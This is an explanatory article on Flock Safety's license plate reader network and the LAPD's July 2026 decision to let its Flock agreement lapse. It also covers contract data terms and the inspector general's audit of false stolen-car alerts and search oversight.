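# The Los Angeles police, Flock license plate cameras, and the cities dropping them

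## What are Flock cameras, and how do they track a car?

In July 2026 the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) let its three-year agreement with Flock Safety, an Atlanta surveillance company, expire and stopped using 138 of the company's cameras. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* reported that the department wanted to address civil liberties concerns and get clearer terms on privacy, data ownership and access by outside agencies. Dozens of other American cities and counties had already dropped or rejected Flock cameras.

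A Flock camera is an automated license plate reader, abbreviated ALPR in official documents. Its software reads the plates of passing vehicles and stores each one with a time, a place and a photograph. The technology dates from the 1970s, according to a Flock Safety fact sheet. Flock made the cameras cheap and easy to install, and connected them in a network that lets police in one state search the records from a town's cameras in another.

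### From photograph to stored read

Suppose a silver pickup truck drives past a Flock camera on a roadside pole. The camera wakes and starts taking pictures in less than a tenth of a second, according to an older Flock Safety press sheet, and it can capture several frames of a car moving at up to 75 miles an hour. Infrared lets it work at night. The camera then sends the images wirelessly to Flock's servers.

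Software on those servers reads the plate. It uses machine learning, meaning that engineers train a statistical model on many example images instead of writing rules for what each letter looks like. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the company trains its models on the plate designs of all 50 states, including plates with stacked or undersized characters, and retrains them every week as designs change. The software gives every reading a confidence score and flags the doubtful ones.

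Machine learning also classifies the truck itself from the same picture. Lieberman (2026), in *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR*, an article on Flock's website, says the software identifies make, body type, color, decals, bumper stickers, roof racks, toolboxes, and whether the plate is temporary or missing. Flock has marketed this description as a "Vehicle Fingerprint" and, more recently, a "Vehicle Signature." BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* adds damage and aftermarket wheels to the list, and notes that the cameras also catalogue bicycles.

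Lieberman says the software is over 96 percent accurate at recognizing characters and over 97 percent accurate at identifying the issuing state. Those are the company's own figures, and Lieberman does not say whether the 96 percent refers to whole plates or single characters. If it refers to whole plates, the software could misread as many as one plate in 25 before any filtering.

Each recorded sighting of a plate by a camera is called a read. In Los Angeles, a read consists of the plate number, the date, time and location, and a photo of the vehicle, according to the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Office of the Inspector General. The office is the watchdog of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that sets policy for the LAPD. The cameras record any plate in public view, including plates on cars in open driveways.

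The system stores the pickup's read even if no one is looking for the pickup. The length of time it keeps a read, called the retention period, varies. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company cut it to seven for new police customers and let existing customers keep the period they had. Officers can preserve particular reads for longer as evidence in an open case. An agency can also choose a period of up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Flock kept the LAPD's reads much longer, for five years.

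### Alerts and searches

Police use reads in two ways. They get an alert in real time when a camera reads a plate they are already looking for, and they can search stored reads later.

Alerts depend on hot lists, which are databases of wanted plates. Most entries are for stolen cars, missing people or vehicles linked to a crime. Los Angeles officers use three lists, maintained by the California Department of Justice, the LAPD and the county sheriff. On the state list, a stolen car's plate stays until the agency that entered it removes it. The LAPD's manual entries expire after three days, while the sheriff's do not expire automatically. An outdated entry can therefore trigger a false alert even when the camera reads the plate correctly.

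Comparing a read with a hot list needs no machine learning. Flock's software checks both the plate and the issuing state against the list, discards low-confidence reads and sends an alert for any remaining match. In an LAPD car, the alert appears on the dashboard computer. It does not immediately show why the plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up. Langley describes an alert as "a lead, not a conclusion," and department policy requires officers to try to verify the match before they stop anyone.

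Customers can create their own hot lists, which don't have to involve crimes. A Flock Safety brochure shows a sample alert for a suspended student entering a campus. Another sample alert is for a black Ford Focus, based on its Vehicle Fingerprint, so alerts can be based on a vehicle's appearance as well as its plate.

A detective investigating Tuesday's burglary might search on Thursday for every read of a particular plate that week. Often the detective has no plate, only a witness who remembers a dark SUV with a roof rack. The detective can then search by those features, narrow the results by place and time, and look through the photographs. Flock has also offered a search by picture. Government Technology reported Langley's account of a Texas agency that had only a side view of a car from a security camera. He said officers uploaded the image, narrowed the results to one vehicle and made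 an arrest within minutes. Flock says that when police search without a full plate, they do so within a week of the sighting more than 90 percent of the time. This is its main argument for the seven-day default.

Other features go beyond finding one car. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes tools that list the vehicles that visited particular places, flag repeat visitors to an area and find vehicles that often appear near one another. In *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a 2024 company presentation that advertised similar features: a "multi geo search" and a way to find vehicles that seem to be moving together. Not all departments use the system this way. The Los Angeles inspector general wrote that the LAPD's plate readers did not look for trends or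 patterns or use facial recognition.

One read places a car at one spot at one moment. Tracking a car requires an archive of many reads. A system that only produced alerts could in principle delete the silver pickup's read as soon as it failed to match a hot list. Searches, however, require police to keep records of the movements of drivers whom nobody suspected of anything at the time. Cox (2026) notes in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* that police typically make these searches without a warrant. Much of the argument over privacy is about the archive, which a shorter retention period would shrink without affecting alerts.

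### Poles and patrol cars

Flock's cameras in Los Angeles stood on poles, but some police cars also carry plate readers. A pole camera reads the plate of every vehicle that passes its location, day and night. The LAPD concentrated its pole cameras at freeway entrances and exits, in places with heavy foot traffic and in areas with more crime.

A reader in a patrol car scans continuously while the car is switched on, so it reads plates wherever officers drive. It also alerts officers who are already close to a wanted vehicle. Some LAPD cars have one reader in the dashboard video system, which covers the area directly ahead, and another on the roof with a higher view. When both read the same wanted plate, the officers get two alerts.

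### One search, thousands of agencies

Each police department that buys Flock cameras has its own network, and its administrator decides who else may search it. The department can keep its plate reads to itself or share them with individual agencies, every agency within a certain distance, or every agency in the state. It can also join National Lookup, Flock's feature for searching the cameras of participating agencies across the country. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a National Lookup search requires a complete plate number, and Flock had disabled the feature in states such as California that forbid sharing across state lines. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found in Flock's documentation that administrators elsewhere turn it on by ticking one box in the settings.

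One search can reach so far because Flock keeps all these departments' reads in one central database. An officer types in a plate and a reason, and the search covers every network whose settings allow that officer's agency, without a separate request to each department. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share reads this way.

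Each search leaves an entry in an audit log, which records who searched, when, for what and with what stated reason. The entry appears in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. On May 9, 2025, for example, a user at a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide search that appeared in the police log in Prosser, a small city in Washington state. The logs do not record what a search found. When Dayton, Ohio, found that outside agencies had run thousands of immigration-related searches that could include its cameras, the city could not determine how many had produced a match.

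Flock Safety says on its page *Controlled Access for Everyone* that "nothing is shared unless the agency turns it on." But some cities found federal immigration agencies searching their cameras without the cities' explicit permission. In August 2026, Flock announced a control that lets an agency allow outside searches of its license plate reads for some offenses, such as car theft, and block them for others, such as immigration violations.

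### Flock and its rivals

Three Georgia Tech alumni, Garrett Langley, Paige Todd and Matt Feury, founded Flock in 2017. Its early customers included many homeowner associations. The cameras were inexpensive and solar-powered, while traditional plate readers at the time cost between $10,000 and $40,000, according to Flock. In *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2022) argued that this business model enlisted private buyers into a centralized government surveillance network.

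Private customers such as Home Depot, Lowe's and the shopping-mall owner Simon remain a large part of the system, and all three share their license plate reads with police. A store or neighborhood association can let police search its cameras but cannot search police cameras. City police may therefore be able to search many cameras that the city never bought and its council never voted on.

The network is a good part of what Flock sells, since each new customer that shares its plate reads makes the system more useful to the others. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), from the civilian body that oversees police in Berkeley, California, attributed Flock's repeated trouble over unauthorized access to this design and argued that it makes wide sharing easier than the public would expect. The board also worried about how much one company would run, since Flock sells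 video cameras, drones and gunshot detectors as well as plate readers. Under the plans then before Berkeley's council, police could have identified a car by its plate, pulled up video of the surrounding streets and sent a drone after it from one screen.

By August 2026, Flock had installed more than 120,000 cameras and was serving about 7,000 law enforcement agencies, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The cameras read license plates about 20 billion times a month, or roughly 5,500 times a day per camera. Investors reportedly valued the company at $8.4 billion that April, according to *What to know about Flock Safety* (Silva, 2026). Growth then fell short of expectations. On December 2, Flock announced it was cutting 28 percent of its staff, and a notice to Georgia officials listed 391 jobs out of 1,409, according to *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (ABC News, 2026).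 Flock also said it would run its drone business, its fastest-growing product line, as a separate brand.

Flock dominates the American market for plate readers but has plenty of competition. Motorola Solutions entered the business in 2019 by buying Vigilant Solutions, an established maker of plate readers. Axon, formerly Taser, sells police stun guns, body cameras and online storage for video evidence. It was an early investor in Flock, according to Flock Safety's *Axon plans to sever APIs with Flock*, and built Flock's recognition software into its in-car camera, the Fleet 3.

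Flock and Axon had what *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026) calls "a nasty public breakup" in early 2025. By then they were selling many of the same products. That April, Axon announced the Outpost, a solar-powered fixed plate reader. It now also offers the Lightpost, which draws its electricity from a streetlight, according to Axon product manager Charley Moore (2026) in *Axon Fusus & Lightpost*.

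Los Angeles used all three vendors. Flock supplied pole cameras, Motorola supplied pole and roof cameras, and Axon supplied the readers inside patrol cars. Axon's evidence storage cannot search for a plate, so LAPD officers used Flock's application to look up what Axon's cameras had read.

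## What did the LAPD decide in July 2026, and why?

The LAPD's agreement with Flock expired on July 11, 2026, and the department suspended its use of Flock until the two sides could settle new terms. On July 14, the Police Commission voted to hold off on new plate readers and new plate reader contracts from any company. By then the department had confirmed it was negotiating a new agreement with Flock.

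### Who paid for the 138 cameras

The LAPD's dealings with Flock go back to at least 2019, according to public records cited in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Communities Demand End to LAPD Partnership with Flock Safety* (2026). The coalition is a community group that campaigns against police surveillance. In 2023, the LAPD and Flock signed a three-year memorandum of understanding under which Flock would provide its plate data free for investigations. That year, the police chief also presented a plan to increase the number of pole cameras by half, and then by half again, over two fiscal years.

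Most of the 138 cameras came after the 2023 agreement, though some news reports say it covered the installation of all of them. After the Palisades fire of January 2025, Flock lent the city 50 cameras to help police deter and investigate looting in the burned area. Another 49 came through the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a nonprofit that is the department's largest source of private money. Homeowners' associations donated the funds, and the Police Commission approved the gifts between December 2024 and May 2025. The coalition says one gift, from a neighborhood association in Cheviot Hills, was worth $200,000. Council District 11, which covers much of the city's coast, paid for the remaining 39 cameras.

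The city itself paid for only 39 of the 138 cameras, all of which stood on the west side of Los Angeles. There had been a fire there, the council office was willing, and residents had money to give. The coalition objected that "wealthy neighborhoods subsidize surveillance" that affects everyone who drives through. The gifts and the loan also let the network grow without the department buying the cameras from its own budget.

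### From the first questions to the expiry

By early 2026 several California cities had left Flock. At the Police Commission's meeting on March 3, Commissioner Jeff Skobin asked the department for a report on its relationship with the company. He wanted to know how the department was "so confident" that federal authorities weren't using its data in immigration roundups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*.

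Chief Jim McDonnell agreed to provide the report. He said he had also ordered an internal audit because a "configuration error" by Flock had reportedly opened plate data from Ventura County to out-of-state and federal agencies. In a blog post the same day, Flock took "full responsibility" for such disclosures and said its older logs were too limited to explain some of them.

On April 28, after Skobin asked about $3.4 million in plate reader funding, Commander Randy Goddard told the Commission that the city attorney's office was preparing a formal $1 contract with Flock, which would not cover buying cameras. Knock LA's *LA City Attorney Pursues $1 Contract with Flock Safety* reported that Goddard said the department would reject any version that did not give it ownership of the data. Flock would need written permission to view, analyze or share the data. The LAPD had stated its main demand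 publicly more than ten weeks before the old agreement expired.

Mayor Karen Bass supported keeping the cameras. Asked about them in a video posted on May 8, she called them "important" and said it would be "unacceptable" for Flock to share data with immigration agencies.

Opponents wanted no contract with Flock at all. On May 6 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued to obtain the department's agreements with the company. The coalition had requested them in February 2024 and received only one expired document from 2025, according to FOX 11's *LAPD sued over Flock Safety license plate cameras*.

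On May 29, Los Angeles City Councilmember Ysabel Jurado introduced a motion asking the Police Commission not to sign any new agreements with Flock, including for pilot programs. It would also have had the LAPD list its existing agreements, camera locations and any access by outside agencies, and draw up a timeline for removing the cameras. The city attorney would have reported on possible violations of the city's sanctuary ordinance, which bars the use of city resources for federal immigration enforcement. The motion went to the council's Public Safety Committee. Two days after the agreement expired, Jurado was still asking the committee to hear the motion.

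Accounts differ on when the agreement ended. Percy's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* and most other reports give July 11, 2026. But the inspector general wrote that the LAPD signed the agreement on June 11, 2023, and that it lasted until June 2026. Rogelberg's *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (2026) also gives June. Jurado's motion gives a different signing date, July 23, 2023.

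The June date is probably a mistake. Records that the coalition quoted in March, months before the expiry made news, give the signing date as July 11, 2023, and the department treated the agreement as ending exactly three years later. If June were correct, the LAPD would have used most of the cameras for a month with no agreement in force. The inspector general's July 10 report described the department's access to them as current and mentioned no such gap.

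### What the agreements let Flock do

The LAPD had at least two agreements with Flock, and they gave nearly opposite answers about who controlled the data.

The 2023 agreement let the department use Flock's service, but Flock kept the right to any recordings or data provided through it. The inspector general found that the company could use them "for any purpose." The clause left the department with little say over what happened to a plate read afterward. It may reflect the original arrangement, in which Flock was letting police see data it regarded as its own.

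The January 2025 agreement for the 50 cameras lent after the fire was more favorable to the city. It accompanies Flock Safety's *Order Form* (2025), which lists the price as $0. The agreement names the LAPD as "sole and exclusive owner" of everything the cameras collected in Los Angeles. Flock could not sell this data and could use it only for the purpose of the loan, which was to help police deal with looting in the fire area. If the city asked for a copy, Flock had to provide it within three business days. Either side could end the agreement with 14 days' notice, after which the LAPD could download its data before Flock deleted it.

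Another clause gave Flock much of that control back. The company could collect, analyze and anonymize the city's data, and train its machine-learning software in the process. It also received a perpetual, worldwide right to use and distribute the anonymized data to improve its products, but could not sell it. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, because improving Flock's products is unrelated to looting in the Palisades.

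Much therefore depends on what counts as anonymized. The agreement requires Flock to remove identifying details permanently, so that no one can identify a person even indirectly. It leaves the method to "commercially available standards." Removing the plate from a photograph might not be enough, since a neighbor could still recognize the car by its dents or stickers.

The inspector general also criticized the 2025 agreement for having no provisions for data breaches or "other liability caused by Flock." The criticism about breaches is right, since nothing in the text requires Flock to tell the city if an intruder gets into the data. But the criticism about liability goes too far, because Flock did agree to defend the city and cover its costs if the company's actions, or faulty equipment or software, led to a claim. The insurance terms were narrower and dealt with accidents during installation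 and removal.

It is also unclear whether the city's lawyers approved these terms. Flock's general counsel and the police chief signed the inspector general's copy, and the chief's signature is undated. The space for the city attorney is blank, although the coalition had told Knock LA that City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto signed off on the agreement.

The agreement expired in July 2025, six months after signing, but the 50 cameras were still on loan a year later. When the inspector general asked for any other agreements covering the Flock cameras, the department could not produce documents that set out its contractual authority or the terms for sharing data. For that last year, the cameras in the Palisades operated either without an agreement of their own or under the 2023 one, whose terms were much weaker for the city. The California State Auditor had already recommended in 2020 that the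 LAPD add data safeguards to its plate reader contracts.

### Why owning the data does not settle who can use it

If the silver pickup passed one of the Palisades cameras in February 2025, the LAPD would own the read under the agreement then in force, but Flock could anonymize it and use the result to train its software indefinitely. The read would be stored on Flock's servers, and detectives in another city could find it if the LAPD's sharing settings allowed it. Rogelberg reported that after the July expiry the department could no longer access the data Flock had stored, and would regain access only under a new contract.

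The license plate reads from Axon's cameras in patrol cars raise the same problem. The LAPD's contract with Axon makes the department the sole owner of those reads. But officers searched them through Flock's application, and the department had no written agreement with either company about how Flock had to protect them. Without such an agreement, the inspector general could not tell what access Flock had to the reads.

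The LAPD's contract with Motorola also directly restricts how the company handles the department's plate data, and these terms would protect drivers even if the contract didn't cover ownership. Motorola cannot give the data to anyone outside the LAPD unless the head of the department's Information Technology Bureau directs it to in writing, and it cannot give the data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) at all. The department may also audit the company's privacy and security program once a year.

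### The department's reasons

Dean Gialamas, the LAPD's chief information officer, told ABC7 that the department was not renewing because of "serious concerns around civil liberties and civil rights issues," particularly the privacy of the data the cameras collected. Smalley's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* quotes him as saying the sticking point was getting "very clear terms about who owns the data, what happens with the data." He said the department would not use Flock "until we can get those data, privacy, security and sharing concerns ..." CALÓ News reported that the department also complained in a statement about unclear terms on breach notification.

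The department wanted the city to own the data and the metadata, meaning the information attached to each image, such as its time and place. It also wanted to bar Flock from passing any of it to another organization or using it to train AI. The LAPD had given Flock the right to train AI on the data in 2025. The department also wanted civil penalties if Flock shared data with agencies that did not follow state and local law, such as ICE, according to FOX 11's *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements*. The 2025 agreement protected the city when someone made a claim against it, but a penalty could apply even if the affected drivers never learned that Flock had shared their data.

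Gialamas said the department's use of the cameras was "inherently not for any immigration purposes." He did not say the department had found that immigration agents had obtained its data. The coalition disputes his claim about the cameras' use, citing a CalMatters report that the LAPD had searched plate data for federal immigration agencies as recently as May 2025.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that the department let the agreement expire partly because the inspector general found that 161 alerts in two months had matched cars that turned out not to be stolen. The department's public explanations do not mention those alerts. The alerts came from Axon's cameras in patrol cars, so leaving Flock would not have prevented them.

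The inspector general's report may still have affected the timing. It came out on Friday, July 10, a day before the agreement expired, and recommended against new plate reader contracts until the city had heard from the public and reassessed its vendors. It did not recommend switching off cameras already in use, but any replacement for the expiring agreement would have been a new contract. If the LAPD had signed one that weekend, it would have gone against the inspector general's advice just before a public meeting on the subject.

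Police leaders continued to defend the technology, though neither McDonnell nor Goddard argued that the old agreements had been good enough. McDonnell told the Commission on July 14 that plate readers were "a very valuable investigative tool" for finding violent offenders and stolen cars, but that the department also had to protect privacy and secure the data. Goddard called them "a proven public safety tool that makes neighborhoods safer."

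### Dropped or paused?

The LAPD stopped using Flock's cameras on July 11, but FOX 11 reported that day that negotiations were continuing. Many headlines said Los Angeles was dropping Flock or ending its contract, and 404 Media called the LAPD the largest police department in the country to drop the company. "Dropped" is a fair description of the cameras' status on July 11, but it is misleading if it suggests a permanent break. Flock called the decision a "disappointing pause," which was closer to the department's own account.

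Flock also called the decision a "surprise" and blamed "current misconceptions," which it hoped to clear up in talks with the department. It said it had always wanted strong privacy protections, auditing and clear oversight. The disagreement is unlikely to have surprised Flock, since Goddard had described the department's conditions in April, but the company may have expected the LAPD to keep the cameras running while they negotiated.

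The Commission's vote on July 14 made a quick return harder. *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) describes the vote as suspending the deployment of Flock's cameras, but the recommendations the commissioners approved apply to every plate reader company. They suspend new cameras and contracts but don't affect existing ones from Motorola and Axon. Before the LAPD makes any new agreement, the public must have a chance to comment and the Commission must approve the terms. This applies whatever the price, so it covers a $1 contract or a free loan like the one in the Palisades. The commissioners also backed annual audits of officers' searches, an explicit warning that misuse can lead to discipline, and a standard way to record stops that begin with an alert.

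The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition claimed the expiry as a victory but did not trust the department's reasons. At a press conference that Tuesday, coalition organizer Grace Zhang said, "This happened because the people organized," according to Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*. Zhang predicted that the department would return with "a cleaner contract, a quieter contract" and keep its plate readers. The coalition wants the LAPD to stop using plate readers altogether, so none of the terms Gialamas sought would satisfy it.

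The timing gives some support to the coalition's claim of credit. Its members had raised Flock at Commission meetings for months, and it wrote to the commissioners about data sharing in March 2025. But when Skobin asked for a report, he also cited news coverage and conversations with city officials, and the department's published reasons don't mention the protests. Outside pressure probably made the old terms harder to renew, though the coalition's influence is hard to separate from that of other cities' departures and the inspector general's review.

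Jurado took a position between the department's and the coalition's. In *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Issues Statement Following LAPD's Pause of Flock Safety Technology* (2026), Jurado said the issue was "never just about one vendor or one contract." Jurado wanted public answers before the city signed with Flock "or any similar company," including whether anyone had searched the data for immigration authorities, what part private donations had played, and what would happen to the reads already collected. Unlike the coalition, Jurado did not call for an end to plate readers in general, although the May motion sought to remove Flock's.

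The office of Los Angeles City Council District 13 told residents in *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) that many people had welcomed the news of July 11 but then learned at a Tuesday meeting that the LAPD "isn't walking away from Flock." It said residents would now be able to comment before the city signed anything. *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that by early October the Commission had approved a new contract with a plate reader company, and the council was considering whether to review that decision.

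## What did the inspector general's audit find?

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined what happened when LAPD plate readers alerted officers to wanted cars. It counted 337 stolen cars recovered, 74 arrests, and 161 alerts for cars that turned out not to be stolen. For most alerts, it could not tell from the department's records what officers had done. The audit, which the commission approved on July 14, also examined the department's contracts and its checks on who searches the data.

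### Which cameras and which alerts

The review covered August 1 to September 30, 2025, when the department's cameras recorded 210,568,103 plate reads, or about 3.5 million a day. When the report came out in July 2026, the LAPD had access to about 1,945 plate readers from three vendors. Axon supplied roughly 1,500 inside patrol cars. Motorola supplied 160 on poles, 140 on car roofs and seven on trailers, and Flock supplied another 138 on poles.

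The inspector general's figures on alerts come only from Axon's application, which covers a much smaller part of the system. When an Axon camera in a patrol car sends an alert, officers can confirm the plate and choose an outcome from a menu, such as "not stolen" or "arrest – felony." The figures leave out Motorola's roof cameras because those don't record what officers did after an alert.

The audit therefore has no results for alerts from Flock's pole cameras. It also doesn't measure how often detectives solved cases by searching stored license plate reads, which the LAPD considers one of the main uses of the system. Its figures don't show how often Flock's 138 cameras helped or misled the police.

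Axon's data contained about 50,180 alerts for 5,911 different plates. Many of the alerts were duplicates, because when several patrol cars arrive at the same scene, each car's camera reads the wanted plate and sends its own alert.

| What the inspector general counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Different plates that set off alerts | 5,911 |
| Plate confirmed, no action recorded | 4,575 |
| Plate confirmed, recorded action unreliable | 1,182 |
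| Plate confirmed, car not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen cars recovered without incident | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on cars not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |
| Pursuits | 9 |

"No action taken" is the menu's default, so the 4,575 include alerts for which officers never chose an outcome. A default entry doesn't show that officers did nothing or that the plate was on the list by mistake, although 404 Media took the figure to mean that police were tracking people "for no readily discernible reason." Some of the cars may have been stolen, but officers couldn't stop them because they were on another call, couldn't turn around safely, or were out of the car when the alert sounded.

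In the 1,182 unreliable entries, officers confirmed the plate but recorded an action that did not match what had happened. Several crews often attended the same stop, and each could enter its own outcome. Only the officers in charge should have entered one, but the data did not identify them.

The categories also overlap. Subtracting the 4,575 and the 1,182 from 5,911 leaves 154 plates, fewer than the 161 cars that weren't stolen, even before counting recoveries or arrests. Some rows may count alerts while others count plates. The inspector general warned that the data was not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

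### Arrests, high-risk stops and pursuits

The arrest figures are the most reliable, because the inspector general checked them against body-camera video and police reports. Officers entered an arrest or criminal charge 85 times in Axon's app, but the final count was 74 arrests from 68 stops. The report describes no similar video check for the 161 cars that weren't stolen or the 337 recoveries.

Most of the arrests were for taking cars. The inspector general listed 34 people charged with taking a vehicle without the owner's consent and 15 with grand theft auto. Another four were charged with evading police, and three with having a gun despite a felony conviction. The remaining charges included robbery and assault with a deadly weapon.

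Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops. In a high-risk stop, they typically call for backup and a helicopter, draw their weapons, and order everyone out of the car. They decide whether to use these tactics partly from what they find when they look up the plate, so an outdated record can affect how they treat a driver as well as whether they stop the car. All 46 stops ended in arrest, however, and the inspector general gave no figure for high-risk stops of drivers whose cars were not stolen.

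Nine alerts led to pursuits, and all nine ended with the suspects in custody. Five drivers surrendered without incident, and three of the other pursuits turned into foot chases. In one of those, officers forced the suspect to the ground. In another, the suspect had driven so erratically that the underside of the car hit the road. The California Highway Patrol took over the ninth pursuit, which also ended in a surrender.

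Officers in the San Fernando Valley made 144 of the 337 recoveries. The inspector general also set out to assess the effect on crime, but did not compare the two months with an earlier period or with patrol cars that had no plate readers. Police might have found some of the 337 cars without an alert.

### Why alerts pointed to cars that weren't stolen

Suppose someone steals the silver pickup in another California city, and the police there return it to its owner the next day. Those police also have to remove the plate from the state hot list. If they haven't by Friday, the camera system on an LAPD patrol car behind the owner can read the plate correctly, match it to the list and alert the officers. The officers then look at the plate and confirm the match, because the camera and software worked as intended and the error is in the outdated record.

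In all 161 cases, officers had confirmed that the plate was a match. The inspector general gave slow updates to hot lists as an example of how such errors happen, but did not trace the cause of each one. In a response quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD said these cases generally came from delays "outside of the Department's control," such as another police agency or a car's owner being slow to clear a plate.

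That is plausible because the LAPD's civilian staff work around the clock to enter and remove records for its own stolen cars, but cannot clear another department's entries. But the inspector general did not report which agencies had entered the 161 plates, so readers cannot check how many were the LAPD's own.

The LAPD's records can also cause problems for other departments. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes a car journalist who was stopped in Minnesota and wrote that the alerts would continue until the LAPD corrected its original report.

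The department does control how its officers respond to an alert. Its policy requires them to try to verify the record before they stop a car. That will catch a misread plate, but it won't help if the database still lists the car as stolen.

Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes Flock's chief executive, Langley, as calling the FBI's national crime database (NCIC) "the biggest issue" and complaining about its "archaic" structure. NCIC is not one of the three hot lists that the inspector general described, so Langley's complaint may not explain the Los Angeles cases.

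### What news reports got wrong

Several news reports blamed Flock for the 161 alerts. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* linked them to Flock's hot list feature, and Smalley, citing 404 Media, wrote that Flock had wrongly identified the cars as stolen. Biometric Update noted that the LAPD used several vendors and cautioned against attributing the finding to Flock alone.

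All 161 alerts came from Axon's in-car system. Flock's software may have read some of the plates, because Axon uses it in one of its cameras. But officers confirmed that those plates matched, so misreading wasn't the problem.

404 Media reported that police had pulled over all 161 drivers, and Slashdot quoted a similar statement from the technology site Futurism. The inspector general wrote only that "subsequent investigations determined the vehicles were not stolen." An investigation could be a traffic stop, a records check from the patrol car, or a look at a parked vehicle.

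Officers probably stopped some of these drivers, but the number is unknown. It could be well below 161 if officers resolved many of the alerts without a stop. It could also be higher, because officers may have stopped other innocent drivers and left the outcome blank.

### Was the error rate 32 percent?

Straight Arrow News reported that Flock's system had a 32.3 percent error rate. Futurism arrived at the same figure by comparing the cars that weren't stolen with the stolen cars that police recovered:

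161 ÷ (161 + 337) = 161 ÷ 498 = 32.3%

This is the share of cars that proved not to be stolen among alerts with one of those two outcomes. If the records were complete, it would be a useful guide to how often stolen-car alerts were out of date. But it leaves out thousands of alerts for which the recorded action was missing or unreliable. It may also leave out the 68 stops that led to arrests, because the inspector general described the 337 cars as recovered "without incident." Adding those stops would lower the figure to 28.4 percent.

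Dividing by all the plates that set off alerts gives a much lower figure:

161 ÷ 5,911 = 2.7%

This is the share of all those plates that officers confirmed as a match but found to be on a car that wasn't stolen. It treats the records for all other plates as correct, including the 4,575 with no action recorded, though some of those records could also have been out of date. The 5,911 may also include plates listed for other reasons, such as a missing person, where "not stolen" would not mean the record was wrong.

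The true share of outdated stolen-car records could be well above 2.7 percent, but the 32.3 percent figure may not be accurate either, because officers did not choose at random which alerts to follow up or which outcomes to record. For example, they may have been more likely to make an entry after recovering a car than after finding that its record was wrong. Both figures are also uncertain because some categories overlap and some entries for the same stop conflict.

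Straight Arrow News also repeated the claim that officers had a one-in-three chance of pulling over an innocent driver. Calculating that chance would require the number of stops, which the inspector general did not have. Some of the 337 recovered cars may have been parked and empty, so a recovery didn't necessarily involve a stop.

The two percentages are also little help in judging how accurately the cameras read plates. Officers can mark an alert as a misread, but the published results don't include a count of those, so the audit can't be used to check Flock's claim that its software is over 96 percent accurate.

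Even without a reliable error rate, the number of errors is substantial. Officers recorded 161 in 61 days, or between two and three a day, from the cameras inside patrol cars alone.

### Who checks the searches

Officers take a two-hour online course and pass a quiz to get an account for searching stored license plate reads. They never have to repeat the training.

The LAPD permits searches for criminal, civil, administrative and other noncriminal investigations, and for "situational awareness operations." Because the list is so broad, a reviewer needs a clear explanation of each search to judge whether it was proper.

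The applications don't ensure that officers provide one. In Flock's application, officers type a case reference and a reason in their own words, then choose an offense from a menu. In Motorola's, they type the case reference and choose a reason from a menu that includes general entries such as "crime analysis." The inspector general found that the resulting records were inconsistent, which made it much harder to audit searches and spot misuse.

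LAPD policy calls for "periodic" audits of access to the system, but the department's Audit Division has issued only one report, in 2022. That report found inactive accounts that the department had failed to close. The LAPD now deactivates accounts after 90 days without use.

In 2020, the California State Auditor examined four law enforcement agencies, including the LAPD, and concluded that they needed to expand their oversight of people who used plate readers. The LAPD responded with an order that called for periodic audits and required the department to keep the reports public indefinitely. The State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses* lists the change as completed in December 2020 and "fully implemented." However, the LAPD produced only one audit in the next five and a half years.

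The department's Information Technology Bureau also reviews search terms every month to check whether officers follow administrative rules. These reviews are not meant to identify misconduct, and the bureau does not formally document them.

At the inspector general's request, the bureau looked for searches containing "immigration" or "ICE" and found none. But the request did not cover other agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, and an officer helping immigration agents could have typed only a case number. The result doesn't rule out the searches on behalf of federal agencies that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says took place in 2025.

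The LAPD checks outside agencies even less. It shares plate data with 15 other California law enforcement agencies, including the Madera County sheriff and the police in nearby Glendale and Torrance and in Hayward, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their agreements forbid them to pass the data on but do not require them to audit their own searches. The LAPD would end an agreement if it found a violation, but it doesn't regularly inspect the agencies' searches.

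The LAPD had no written agreement on Axon's reads inside Flock's application, and its contract with Axon gave no specific terms on how long to keep plate reads, who could search them or how to share them with other police agencies. Officers could search reads from Axon and Motorola for two years. For the remaining three years of storage, only a manager could view them, on special request. The inspector general described no such limit for Flock's data.

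The inspector general reported no misuse by LAPD officers. But the report does not describe a review of individual searches, so it offers little evidence that misuse was rare.

### The three recommendations

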